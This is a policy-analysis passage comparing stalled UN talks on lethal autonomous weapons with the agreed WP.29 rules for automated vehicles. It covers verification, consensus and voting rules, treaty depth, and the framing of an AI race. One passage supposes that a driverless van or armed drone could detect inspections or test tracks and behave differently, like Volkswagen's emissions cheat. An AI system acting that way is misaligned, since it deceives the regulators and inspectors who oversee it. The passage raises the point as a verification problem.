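This approach could draw on the December draft, which proposed limiting the types of target a weapon could attack, how long and over what area it could operate, and how many attacks it could make by itself. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it proposed in an August working paper that other autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature". These are objects such as tanks that are always military objectives, unlike a bridge, which becomes one only because of how an army uses it.

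These limits differ in how easy they are to check:

- Area. Wreckage 40 km outside the permitted zone would be good evidence of a violation or a malfunction. The difficulty is that announcing the zone in advance would warn the enemy. A state could instead seal a description of the zone with a hash before the attack and reveal it later.
- Duration. A drone whose battery lasts 30 minutes cannot search for a whole day, whatever its software allows. For larger drones, an observer would need to track the flight.
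- Target type. Video of a drone hitting a soldier does not show who chose the soldier. If the rule allows a pilot to make that choice but not software, only the records can settle the matter.
- Number of attacks. Outsiders can count explosions, but they may not know how many of them a person approved.

Limits on hardware are the easiest to check. That is an advantage of the previous section's suggested exception for air defence at fixed sites, because a satellite photograph can show that a gun is bolted to the ground beside a power station, though not whether it is in manual or automatic mode.

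### Checking cars, and a car that recognised the test

Regulators have far more ways to check driverless vehicles than governments have to check a rival's autonomous weapons. They can audit the manufacturer, run tests, read the vehicle's recorder, collect incident reports and order recalls. The manufacturer is also subject to the law of the country where it sells its vehicles, while no government has comparable power over a rival's army.

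Disclosing how a civilian vehicle works is also less risky than disclosing how a weapon works. If a safety case leaked, a competitor might learn how a van detects pedestrians at night, and the manufacturer could lose sales, but the leak would not weaken its country's defences. Video of streets near military bases is an exception. Governments can also rely on one another's work. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement, but its delegate told WP.29's working party in January that it issues no type approvals itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

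Even so, a manufacturer can deceive regulators for years. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Regulators in Europe and the United States had approved the cars, and in the United States the fraud had begun with the 2009 models.

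A driverless van could cheat in the same way, perhaps more easily, because its software already has to recognise its surroundings. It might identify a test track and drive more cautiously there. The drone with two modes could switch to manual whenever it detected an inspection.

The method that exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud would not work for weapons, because nobody can rent a rival's armed drone to test it. Researchers at West Virginia University did not need Volkswagen's permission to put measuring equipment into ordinary diesel cars and drive them on public roads, where the results were far worse than in the laboratory. Regulators could similarly compare crash reports and recorder data from driverless vans with the manufacturer's tests.

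### Weapons bans without inspectors

Several successful weapons bans have no verification system. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding bullets, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers, and note that states regularly respect them. On this view, negotiators should agree on a rule for LAWS first and worry less about detecting violations.

This argument works well for weapons that give an army little advantage. States are then in an assurance game, where a state that trusts the others to hold back has no reason to cheat. Blinding an enemy soldier adds little when a bullet would stop him anyway. Autonomous guidance is more tempting because it can greatly reduce the number of drones an army needs for each hit. Some violations of the older bans are also easier to recognise. A surgeon can find fragments that an X-ray missed, but cannot tell from a wound whether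 a person or a program chose the target.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might work with fairly light checks if armies mainly want autonomy for attacking vehicles and radar stations. Gubrud and Altmann thought that records, inspections and investigations would be enough for weapons aimed at people and at ordinary military targets, but they expected that weapons of strategic importance might need stronger measures.

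There is little direct evidence that difficulty verifying compliance caused the disappointing result in November. Altmann was struck in 2024 by how much less prominent verification was than in earlier arms control debates. In September 2026, opponents of a treaty still talked mainly about existing law and unfinished technical work. Stein's account predicts long arguments about both definitions and inspection, but the GGE argued mostly about definitions.

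Governments may have said little about verification because they thought it unimportant, or because they thought it hopeless. An American government commission on AI had called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended research into how to verify it. A successful trial of sealed records would help show which explanation is right. It should make governments that mainly fear cheating more willing to negotiate, but it would give those that simply want the weapons no reason to change their minds.

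## Voting rules and the strength of obligations

Voting rules are a common alternative to verification as an explanation of the November result, but they may not fully account for it. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can stop a decision, whereas countries at WP.29 vote. But one of the two texts on driverless vehicles that WP.29 adopted in June also needed consensus.

### Two forums in which one state can block

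An Executive Committee of all the parties to the 1998 Agreement decides on global technical regulations. Its voting rules are in Annex B of the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998):

1. At least half of the parties must be present. For this purpose the EU and its member states count as one party.
2. Each party has one vote. The EU may vote on behalf of those of its members that are parties, as long as none of them votes separately.
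3. A regulation passes if no party present and voting objects. A party that abstains counts as not voting.
4. A party that objects must explain why in writing within 60 days, or it counts as having voted in favour. If every objector misses the deadline, the regulation passes the next day.

According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, 12 parties voted for the global ADS regulation on 24 June: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. CTV News reported 13 votes in favour. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Any of the 12 could have stopped the regulation by voting no and sending a letter by 23 August.

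Russia and the United States therefore had a veto in both forums in the same year, and neither used it against the vehicle rules. The consensus rule alone can't explain why the two negotiations ended differently. It also doesn't always produce deadlock in the CCW, whose parties have adopted five protocols and the September report by consensus.

The rule may still have made agreement on weapons harder, because consensus is less likely in a larger group. If each state had an independent 1% chance of objecting, 15 states would all agree 86% of the time, but 128 states only 28% of the time. But this calculation doesn't fit November very well, because the main objections came from a few governments, including two of the 12 that had voted yes in June.

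How often the CCW needs consensus probably matters more. The expert group had to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), and Russia held up even the agenda in November. In 2025 all three regional groups at first failed to find anyone to chair the annual meeting. One eventually nominated a Ugandan ambassador, on the understanding that the meeting would last only one day. The 1998 Agreement gives a lone objector fewer opportunities. For example, two-thirds of the parties voting can elect a chair, and a third can put a national regulation on the list of candidates for harmonisation if the EU, Japan or the United States is among them.

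Vetoing the vehicle rules would also have achieved less than a veto in the CCW, which leaves existing law as it is. Russia said it wanted that outcome. If the United States had blocked the global vehicle regulation, it would have lost the version that suits self-certification, and the parties to the 1958 Agreement could still have adopted, by majority vote, their nearly identical text for type approval.

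### What a yes vote commits a state to

Under Article 6 of the 1998 Agreement, a regulation enters a Global Registry on the day it passes. This does not yet bind any manufacturer. Article 7 then gives each party that voted in favour some duties:

- It must put the regulation through its own rule-making process and "seek to make a final decision expeditiously".
- If it adopts the regulation, it must tell the UN Secretary-General within 60 days when it will begin to apply it.
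- If it decides against adoption, it must say so in writing within 60 days and give the basis for its decision.
- If it hasn't decided after a year, it must report what it has done and when it expects to decide. It must do this again every year until it decides.

If the United States is still undecided on 24 June 2027, its first report will be due by 23 August. The treaty sets no limit on the number of reports, so a government could stay undecided for decades. It could also let compliant vehicles into its market without adopting the regulation, or adopt the regulation and later repeal it after giving notice and reasons.

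Under the treaty, only parties that vote yes have these duties, so Albania doesn't have to explain anything. A party that votes yes can still decide against adopting a new regulation without showing that adoption is impossible, because the treaty doesn't specify which reasons are good enough. NHTSA's description in January differed a little on both points. It wrote that every party is "expected" to start incorporating all or part of a new regulation, and that a party which finds it "cannot" do so would give written notice of the cause.

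A weak international duty can still lead to strict national rules. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's more detailed national standards will be mandatory and will cover both cars that sometimes need a person to take over and cars that can manage without one under certain conditions. The preamble to the 1998 Agreement recognises the right to go further than the common text. Governments could therefore add stricter rules at home or decline to adopt the common text, so none had a strong reason to vote against it.

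A yes to treaty negotiations in November would have carried even less legal obligation, since no government would have had to join the resulting protocol. The difference may be in what governments expect to happen next. American officials knew in advance from Article 7 what their vote could lead to. Governments can't know this about a mandate on LAWS, which might produce a modest code of practice or a ban that allies and voters press a government to join.

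### A majority vote with a way out

The 1958 Agreement creates stronger obligations, although no single state can block a regulation. A regulation must first pass a vote of the parties by a qualified majority. For amendments, this is four-fifths of those present and voting, with a quorum of half the parties, according to an agenda on GlobalAutoRegs (2020). CTV News reported that more than half of the 62 parties took part in June and voted unanimously.

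Unanimity is not unusual there. GlobalAutoRegs records that 35 of 62 parties were present for another 2026 vote, on Regulation 177, and all voted in favour. Under a four-fifths rule, eight votes against would have defeated the proposal. The majority rule may influence the outcome even when everyone votes yes, because a delegate who could be outvoted has a reason to settle for a small change in the drafting group.

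Even after the vote, Regulation 185 will fail if more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 of 62) object within the six months that began on 30 July. Otherwise it will enter into force at the end of January 2027. The EU's 27 members could block it by themselves, but Russia or Japan alone could not.

A wait of this length is normal, since GlobalAutoRegs lists 20 October as the expected date for new regulations that WP.29 adopted in March. UN News wrongly forecast a wait of about a month, possibly because it confused the two texts. The global regulation entered its registry immediately.

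A party can also opt out. According to the United Nations notification, Regulation 185 will not enter into force for a party that has notified its disagreement or its intention not to apply the regulation on that date. A party that stays silent is bound, even if it missed the vote in June. Under the CCW, by contrast, a state must take a formal step before a protocol binds it.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement | CCW |
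|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes to adopt a text | A qualified majority, then objections from no more than a fifth of parties in six months | No objection from any party voting | No objection from any party |
| Can one state block it? | No | Yes, if it explains why in writing | Yes |
| What the text requires of a state | To apply it and recognise others' approvals, unless the state opts out | To consider adopting it, if the state voted yes | Nothing, until the state joins the protocol |

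### Depth and participation

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with their treaties because most treaties ask for little the states wouldn't have done anyway, which is a reason to be wary of easy agreements. They were answering scholars who had concluded from states' usual compliance that enforcement was less important than people thought. They called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. The deeper the agreement, the more each state can gain by cheating, and the more enforcement the agreement needs.

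By this measure, the depth of the same text can differ between parties. The global ADS regulation requires little of the United States, which was already writing its own rules. Regulation 185 requires more of a country that had no ADS rules and will have to accept vehicles that a foreign authority has approved.

The argument is about compliance, but depth affects participation in a similar way. Suppose ten states differ in how deep a limit on some weapon they would accept. The most reluctant would accept a depth of at most 1, the next at most 2, and so on up to 10. Let the effect of a limit be its depth multiplied by the percentage of the world's stock of the weapon that it covers.

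| Depth | States that join | Effect if all ten have equal stocks | Effect if the two most reluctant have 40% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 9 | 180 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 300 | 75 |

If all ten states have equal stocks of weapons, six of them could achieve three times as much with a deep agreement as all ten could by consensus. But if two reluctant states have most of the weapons, a deep agreement without them achieves less than a shallow one that everybody accepts.

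Singapore argued in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without the most capable states. That argument depends on LAWS being like the cases in the last column. This is probably true of large, long-range swarms but less true of small drones, since guidance modules are cheap and many countries could build their own.

### Could states opt out of a weapons treaty?

Opting out of a vehicle regulation does limited damage because most of the loss falls on the country that opts out. If a small country declines Regulation 185, a van company may lose one market, but it still saves money by using a common rule everywhere else. The country itself cannot issue Regulation 185 approvals that other countries must recognise.

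In a weapons treaty, one state's departure can make others leave, because restraint is worth much less to a state whose rival arms. Suppose state A refuses to join a treaty among five states. B will stay only if no state is outside, C if at most one is, D if at most two are, and E if at most three are. A's refusal drives out B, then C, D and E in turn, leaving no members. If B would accept one outsider, all four would stay.

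The threat a state faces from another's drones depends largely on where it is. Estonia has far more to fear from drones based in Russia than New Zealand does. The General Assembly's 2024 vote on LAWS may reflect this difference. Russia voted against the resolution, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). None of the six had abstained or voted no in committee the year before. However, some governments may have objected to the 2024 resolution's call for consultations outside the CCW. Fiji and Nicaragua also abstained, almost certainly for reasons other than fear of Russian drones.

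A treaty could reduce a state's risk of being the only one to hold back by taking effect only after particular rivals had joined. The 1998 Agreement would enter into force with five parties if they included the European Community, Japan and the United States. After about 16 months, eight parties would be enough if they included at least one of those three. Without a fallback like this, every state whose membership is required can block the treaty. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty names 44 states that must ratify it, and it has still not entered into force.

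Alternatively, states could promise not to use certain autonomous weapons against anyone who also refrains. Many governments accepted the 1925 ban on gas warfare on similar terms, reserving the right to reply in kind. Such a promise protects a state from fighting at a disadvantage, but it would do little to slow an arms race because every state would want a stock of the weapons in case an enemy broke its word.

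### General Assembly resolutions

Governments that want a treaty can avoid the CCW's consensus rule by going to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on LAWS in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations. In 2024 the vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. In November 2025 it was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

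These majorities are much larger than the group of about 100 states that wanted or were open to a binding instrument, but the resolutions asked for much less. The 2025 text called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". It noted the Secretary-General's appeals for a treaty but did not start negotiations. The previous resolution had arranged consultations, which 96 states attended in May 2025, while the new one only encouraged states to hold further exchanges. Roughly 60 governments seem willing to vote for resolutions expressing concern about LAWS but not to commit to a treaty, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have expected.

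Weak obligations don't guarantee support from the main military powers. In November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two non-binding resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One was a general resolution that passed by 166 votes to 5, which suggests that almost all other states found it harmless. The two governments may have objected mainly to what it might lead to, rather than to its requirements.

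The Assembly could go further and open treaty negotiations by majority vote. It has already overcome one veto on an arms treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, but supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The treaty has been in force since 2014, though Russia never signed it and the United States signed but did not ratify. China joined in 2020, so a major power that stays out at first may still join later.

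For LAWS, this route would include countries outside the CCW and prevent a few governments from deleting a prohibition on the last night of negotiations. It would also remove the pressure on drafters in the CCW to find wording the United States or Russia might accept.

### A treaty among willing states

Like-minded governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the Ottawa landmine treaty. They could restore the requirements that the GGE dropped in September, such as human review of targets identified by AI. They could also test sealed attack records with one another, which would give them useful experience even if no rival took part.

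The immediate effect on the battlefield would be small. Most members would be giving up weapons they were unlikely to build, so they would comply well, but this would prove little. Any members that felt threatened would be under pressure to leave.

But Russia's behaviour suggests that such a treaty might have some effect. If Russia's payoffs were those in the arms matrix, it should have welcomed a protocol that restrained other countries and that it was free not to join. Instead, it resisted the word "negotiate". It may have expected a protocol to make the weapons politically damaging even for states that did not join. Or it may have expected no serious rival to join, so that a protocol would embarrass Russia and bring it no benefit.

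In a 1998 article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group which starts with the states keenest to cooperate and admits others gradually can achieve deeper cooperation than one that includes everyone from the start. For LAWS, this would depend on giving outsiders a reason to join later. A trade agreement can offer market access, and a weapons treaty might offer joint research on air defence or a share of inspection data, but its members would need to have something the military powers wanted.

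### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, test them thoroughly, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not.

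The declaration has no legal force and no inspectors. Its advantage is speed, because armed forces can start exchanging test methods without waiting for parliaments to ratify anything. It also let the United States, which wrote it, choose the terms. The United States asked for care and testing and didn't prohibit any class of weapon.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a call to action. A similar number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, this time without China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China were not.

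None of these texts was legally binding, so the burden of legal obligation can't explain why support fell. The United States had endorsed the first two texts under a different administration. Four months after declining to endorse the third at A Coruña, it voted for the global ADS regulation, which created at least a small legal duty. American carmakers had asked for that vote because they hoped to gain from a common rule. At A Coruña, officials who already considered their own military rules adequate could expect to gain little by signing, especially if China wasn't going to sign.

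The 35 signatories can still use the text to compare how they test weapons and how they assign responsibility for an attack. Some of them buy American weapons and could write the same tests into their contracts. American manufacturers would then have to pass those tests to make the sale, even though the United States declined to sign the text.

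## How an issue comes to be seen as a contest

American officials may have voted for common rules on driverless cars and declined to sign a text on military AI because each decision served the country's interests. If so, they were only describing the payoffs when they talked about each issue. Framing has an effect of its own only if a government with the same payoffs would have acted differently if its officials had seen the issue differently.

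The games from earlier sections suggest where competitive framing could change a government's choice. Trust makes no difference in the original arms matrix, so a speech that makes X more suspicious of Y does not change X's choice there. In the assurance game, X restrains itself only if it thinks Y has at least a two-thirds chance of doing the same. Suppose X puts that chance at 70%. Restraint is then worth 2.4 on average and arming 2.35. If a year of speeches about a race lowers X's estimate to 60%, arming becomes the better choice, even though the payoffs are the same. In the vehicle matrix, competitive talk could raise k, the weight that Y gives to its rival's gains, but Y would turn down rule A only once k passed 2/3. Framing should therefore have the most effect on governments that are nearly indifferent between their options.

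### Threats to survival

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes a kind of framing called securitisation. Someone with authority, usually a government, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and argues that the threat justifies exceptional measures like secrecy, emergency spending or skipping a legal review. This succeeds only if the audience, which may be a parliament or the voters, tolerates measures it would otherwise have resisted.

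The theory applies to real and imaginary threats alike, so alarming language in a speech is weak evidence that the language changed anything. Better evidence would be that the language came before the policy, and before any change in the rival's forces that could explain both the language and the policy. It would also include officials skipping a step they would normally take and giving the threat as their reason. Private records would help too. If ministers talk about survival in public but export revenue in private, the public language is probably not why they acted.

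Recent American policy on military AI includes some exceptional measures. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the armed forces' use of AI. In February the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic, which had tried to restrict military uses of its models, a supply-chain risk. Both steps fit the theory, though a government might also remove barriers because it calculated that speed was worth the danger.

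Harsher language can't explain US opposition to a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems, because the opposition came first. The Biden administration rejected such a treaty in December 2021 and proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, years before the Trump administration began to promise dominance in AI. The language might help to explain why the United States stopped endorsing non-binding texts such as the one at A Coruña, but the change of president altered much else at the same time.

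### Zero-sum beliefs

Some people may be more inclined than others to see a contest. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023 for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. They asked how strongly respondents agreed with four statements that one group's gains generally come at the expense of others, covering ethnic groups, income classes, non-US citizens, and trading countries.

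The answers were correlated, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.57, so someone who thinks that trade is zero-sum is more likely to think the same about income. The researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. People with high scores tended to favour redistribution, affirmative action and tighter immigration rules. Democrats scored a little higher on average. They were more zero-sum about ethnicity, trade and income, while Republicans were more zero-sum about citizenship. In data from 72 countries, people who had grown up during faster economic growth were less zero-sum, which suggests that people in a stagnating country might be more receptive to talk of a contest.

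These results are hard to apply to arms control. Chinoy and colleagues measured beliefs and did not test whether anyone's language had produced them. Their only question about relations between countries was about trade. They also counted the belief that a contest leaves the two sides worse off in total as zero-sum thinking. The difference is crucial for a treaty, because a person who thinks an arms race hurts both sides has a reason to want limits, while a person who thinks one side gains exactly what the other loses has none.

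### Experiments with competitive wording

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment that tested competitive messages on American respondents. All of them first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, and some then read a short news article. One version quoted a national security official who wanted to stay ahead of China, and another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. A third gave a similar warning from Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to use AI for everyone's good.

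The Musk article reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The other two articles had little effect, even though Hawking and Musk had warned of the same danger, so it is unclear why the results differed. The experiment also could not show the effect of the words "arms race", because the comparison group had read them too. Support for more military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation with China (a correlation of −0.05), and many people wanted both.

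*AI on the Battlefield?*, based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, found a similar separation. News that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons made respondents more supportive of such weapons. But competition from other countries did not affect their support for global cooperation to limit AI in war. Gallup's figures also suggest that a rival's example matters. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons and that 53% would do so if other nations developed them first. (Gallup asked two questions and did not run a randomised experiment.)

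These surveys changed both the facts and the wording. A state has more to lose by holding back when a rival has a weapons programme, so respondents who change their minds when they hear of one may be reasoning correctly about payoffs. A cleaner test would give everyone the same facts and vary only whether the text called the situation a race.

Falling behind may matter more than the language used to describe a competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe AI development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. This pattern came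 from exploratory analyses and needs to be replicated. If officials behave the same way, telling them that China is overtaking them could be more dangerous than telling them that they are in a race.

An experiment in China came closer to securitisation, because its participants became willing to give something up. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* found that reminding internet users of the technology rivalry made them more willing to share their data with private companies. The effect was stronger among men and university graduates, which the researchers attributed to nationalism. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reported an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed people's views, but whether the enemy was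 a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

These effects could be weaker or stronger among officials than among survey respondents. A diplomat has heard the arguments many times and can read intelligence reports, so one more article should change little. But the diplomat may also have spent years among colleagues who all describe the issue in the same terms, which could have more influence than the single paragraph a respondent reads a minute before answering.

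The surveys are better evidence of what voters would accept. A RAND survey found that most Americans considered their country's leadership in AI crucial. Yet when Change Research asked voters to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The two results are compatible, since people can value leadership and value safety more, but a politician can cite either one alone to support a position. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, suggests that stories about shared benefits might help people in rival countries trust each other. Li's evidence is that people who already see AI as beneficial trust foreign governments and institutions more, so nobody yet knows whether hearing such stories would increase trust.

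### The language of an AI race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. They distinguished this danger from the dangers of an actual race, in which developers might neglect safety, and from the dangers of one party winning. Such talk might convince governments that they had no time to consult one another and make a rival's ordinary research look hostile. In an assurance game, it could start a race.

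American officials now routinely describe AI as a contest. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and set "global dominance" as the goal. CIGI notes that the 2025 National Security Strategy promises that the United States will dominate autonomous weapons.

Chinese officials have used different language for different audiences. China's 2017 national plan for AI called the technology a new focus of international competition and aimed for world leadership by 2030. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, addressed to other governments, emphasised cooperation and objected to exclusive blocs. China had good reason to object to blocs however it viewed the rivalry, since American export controls were cutting it off from advanced chips.

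Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the language of a race is changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand their relationship. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more specifically that the arms-race frame leads governments to endorse "responsible AI" while they postpone or dilute actual constraints. Governments do behave this way, but those that disliked constraints for other reasons would behave the same way.

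Some people who frame AI as a contest also profit from doing so. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says of Washington, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." According to the article, some advocates are sincere, but others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. Their statements are therefore poor evidence of what the country would gain or lose.

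The rivalry between the United States and China exists, and an official who refused to mention it would be misleading the public. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) calls for cooperation but acknowledges that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have strengthened the perception of China as a leading AI power. The two countries' armed forces also plan for a possible war with each other. These facts support the word "rivalry", but "race" also implies a finishing line and one winner, and Babic and Wong (2026) call "AI race" a misnomer. American policy has not always fitted the word either. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China for a 25% fee. A government that thought its survival depended on staying ahead would be unlikely to allow this, unless it believed the sales would keep China dependent on American chips.

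Governments can also act on a mistaken belief about a race after evidence has contradicted it. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy's warnings may have made the buildup hard to stop, but the US Air Force wanted even more missiles and would have pressed for them anyway.

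Competitive language does not by itself block cooperation, and the clearest evidence from Geneva is the agreement on driverless vehicles. In April 2025, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the United States was "in a race with China to out-innovate" as his department announced a new framework for automated vehicles. Fourteen months later, the United States voted with China for the global regulation on automated driving systems. Companies can compete to build the best vehicle while following the same safety rules.

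### Who speaks for a state

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the agency, at the State Department's request, heads the American delegation to WP.29 and its six working parties. Engineers from industry and international standards organisations also worked on the draft. In the talks on LAWS, disarmament ambassadors and government lawyers do most of the speaking. "Diplomats are very slow," the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer admitted to reporters in November, according to ABC News.

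Which agency handles an issue can affect which payoffs a government considers. When NHTSA sought public comment on the ADS draft, it asked about technical merit, compatibility with American standards, the effect on innovation, and supporting data, but not about how much China would gain. The Commerce Department asks who wrote the software in the same cars, and that question led to its connected-vehicle restrictions.

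But governments consider the issue when they choose which agency will handle it. The State Department could leave WP.29 to a road-safety regulator because nobody expected a rule on brakes to affect the balance of power. Otherwise, it would probably have sent its own people. The Commerce Department handles Chinese software because officials already saw the software as a security risk. Comparing delegations therefore can't separate the effect of sending engineers from the reasons for sending them.

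Engineers may not be able to resolve the hard questions. The ADS drafters never settled how to measure a "competent and careful" driver. Technical experts can also agree without their governments following. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, American and Chinese AI researchers have kept working together, and in March 2026 some of them met at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare regulations. Meanwhile, their governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement.

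Industry's influence depends on what it stands to gain. Carmakers pressed for common rules at WP.29 because they sell the same models in many countries. An arms manufacturer sells mostly to its own government and its allies, so it loses nothing if a rival's army follows a different rule. Inviting arms manufacturers to the CCW would be unlikely to create similar pressure for common rules, and it might strengthen the opposition to limits.

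WP.29's postponed work on connectivity could provide a better test. Security officials may join the delegations once hacking and remote control are on the agenda. If delegates then find it harder to agree even on points unrelated to security, such as the format of crash reports, that would suggest that who is negotiating matters as well as the payoffs.

### Killer robots, dignity and human control

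The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch and other groups launched in 2013, tried to make autonomous weapons a humanitarian issue by asking what machines should be allowed to do to people, a question on which allies and rivals could in principle agree. The CCW held its first expert meeting on the subject in 2014. In 2020, 30 states were calling for a ban. The campaign's 2026 count of 98 states includes those merely open to negotiating, so comparing the two figures overstates the growth in support. The campaign's influence on vocabulary is clearer, since even governments that reject a treaty now discuss how much human control a weapon needs.

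Supporters of a ban have also used the language of competition. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, recalls an open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of a "military AI arms race". Such a warning can backfire if people conclude that their own country should start competing.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with that worry. In a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, those who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some respondents may think their army cannot do without such a powerful and dangerous technology, though others may simply regard AI as important in every way.

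The same survey showed the limits of the humanitarian frame. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses in every country, but its average score fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89 out of 7). Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was associated with lower support for that use (standardised coefficient −0.17), but had almost no association with support for the six uses together (−0.02). The question about autonomous force described a defence system, so a question about an attacking swarm might have produced stronger opposition.

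Campaigners have also appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Survey experiments make this argument harder to make. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) reports that Americans' views varied with how the researcher presented the weapons, and concludes that it was too early to say the public conscience had rejected them.

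In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer thought campaigners were relying on the wrong argument. The campaign had stressed that autonomous weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians, an argument that had worked against landmines. This argument implies that a machine that can tell them apart is acceptable, so every improvement in image recognition weakens the case. Rosert and Sauer preferred to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

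In 2021 the political scientists Rosert and Sauer extended this criticism to the campaign's whole strategy, which they thought was modelled too closely on earlier weapons bans. The campaigns for those bans had opposed a recognisable object that caused a recognisable injury. Autonomy, however, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it causes no distinctive injury. The phrase "killer robots" got attention but sounded like science fiction, which helped opponents to call regulation premature. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to demand a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. They also wanted supporters to challenge the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus, which they did not think the convention strictly required.

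Much of this criticism has held up. The GGE's long dispute over how to define autonomous weapons is what one would expect if they are not a natural category. The September text requires "control and human judgement", a weak version of the duty Rosert and Sauer recommended. The complaint about science fiction has lost most of its force since the war in Ukraine.

Their preferred argument, which appeals to dignity, has had less success. The GGE dropped references to ethics from its final text. Opponents may have found them empty or feared that they would lead to a prohibition. The argument also has philosophical difficulties. Like an autonomous weapon, an artillery shell cannot consider its victims, and a soldier might rather face an accurate machine than a frightened conscript. A defender can answer that a person at least decided to fire the shell. But the argument gives no reason to restrict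 a drone that attacks an empty radar station, so it leaves out many weapons that could start a war by accident.

Some writers think the demand for a treaty has become an unhelpful way to frame the issue. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that "ban or bust" talk narrows what counts as success and may hide points on which states already agree. Campaigners could reply that governments that want to delay would welcome a lower standard.

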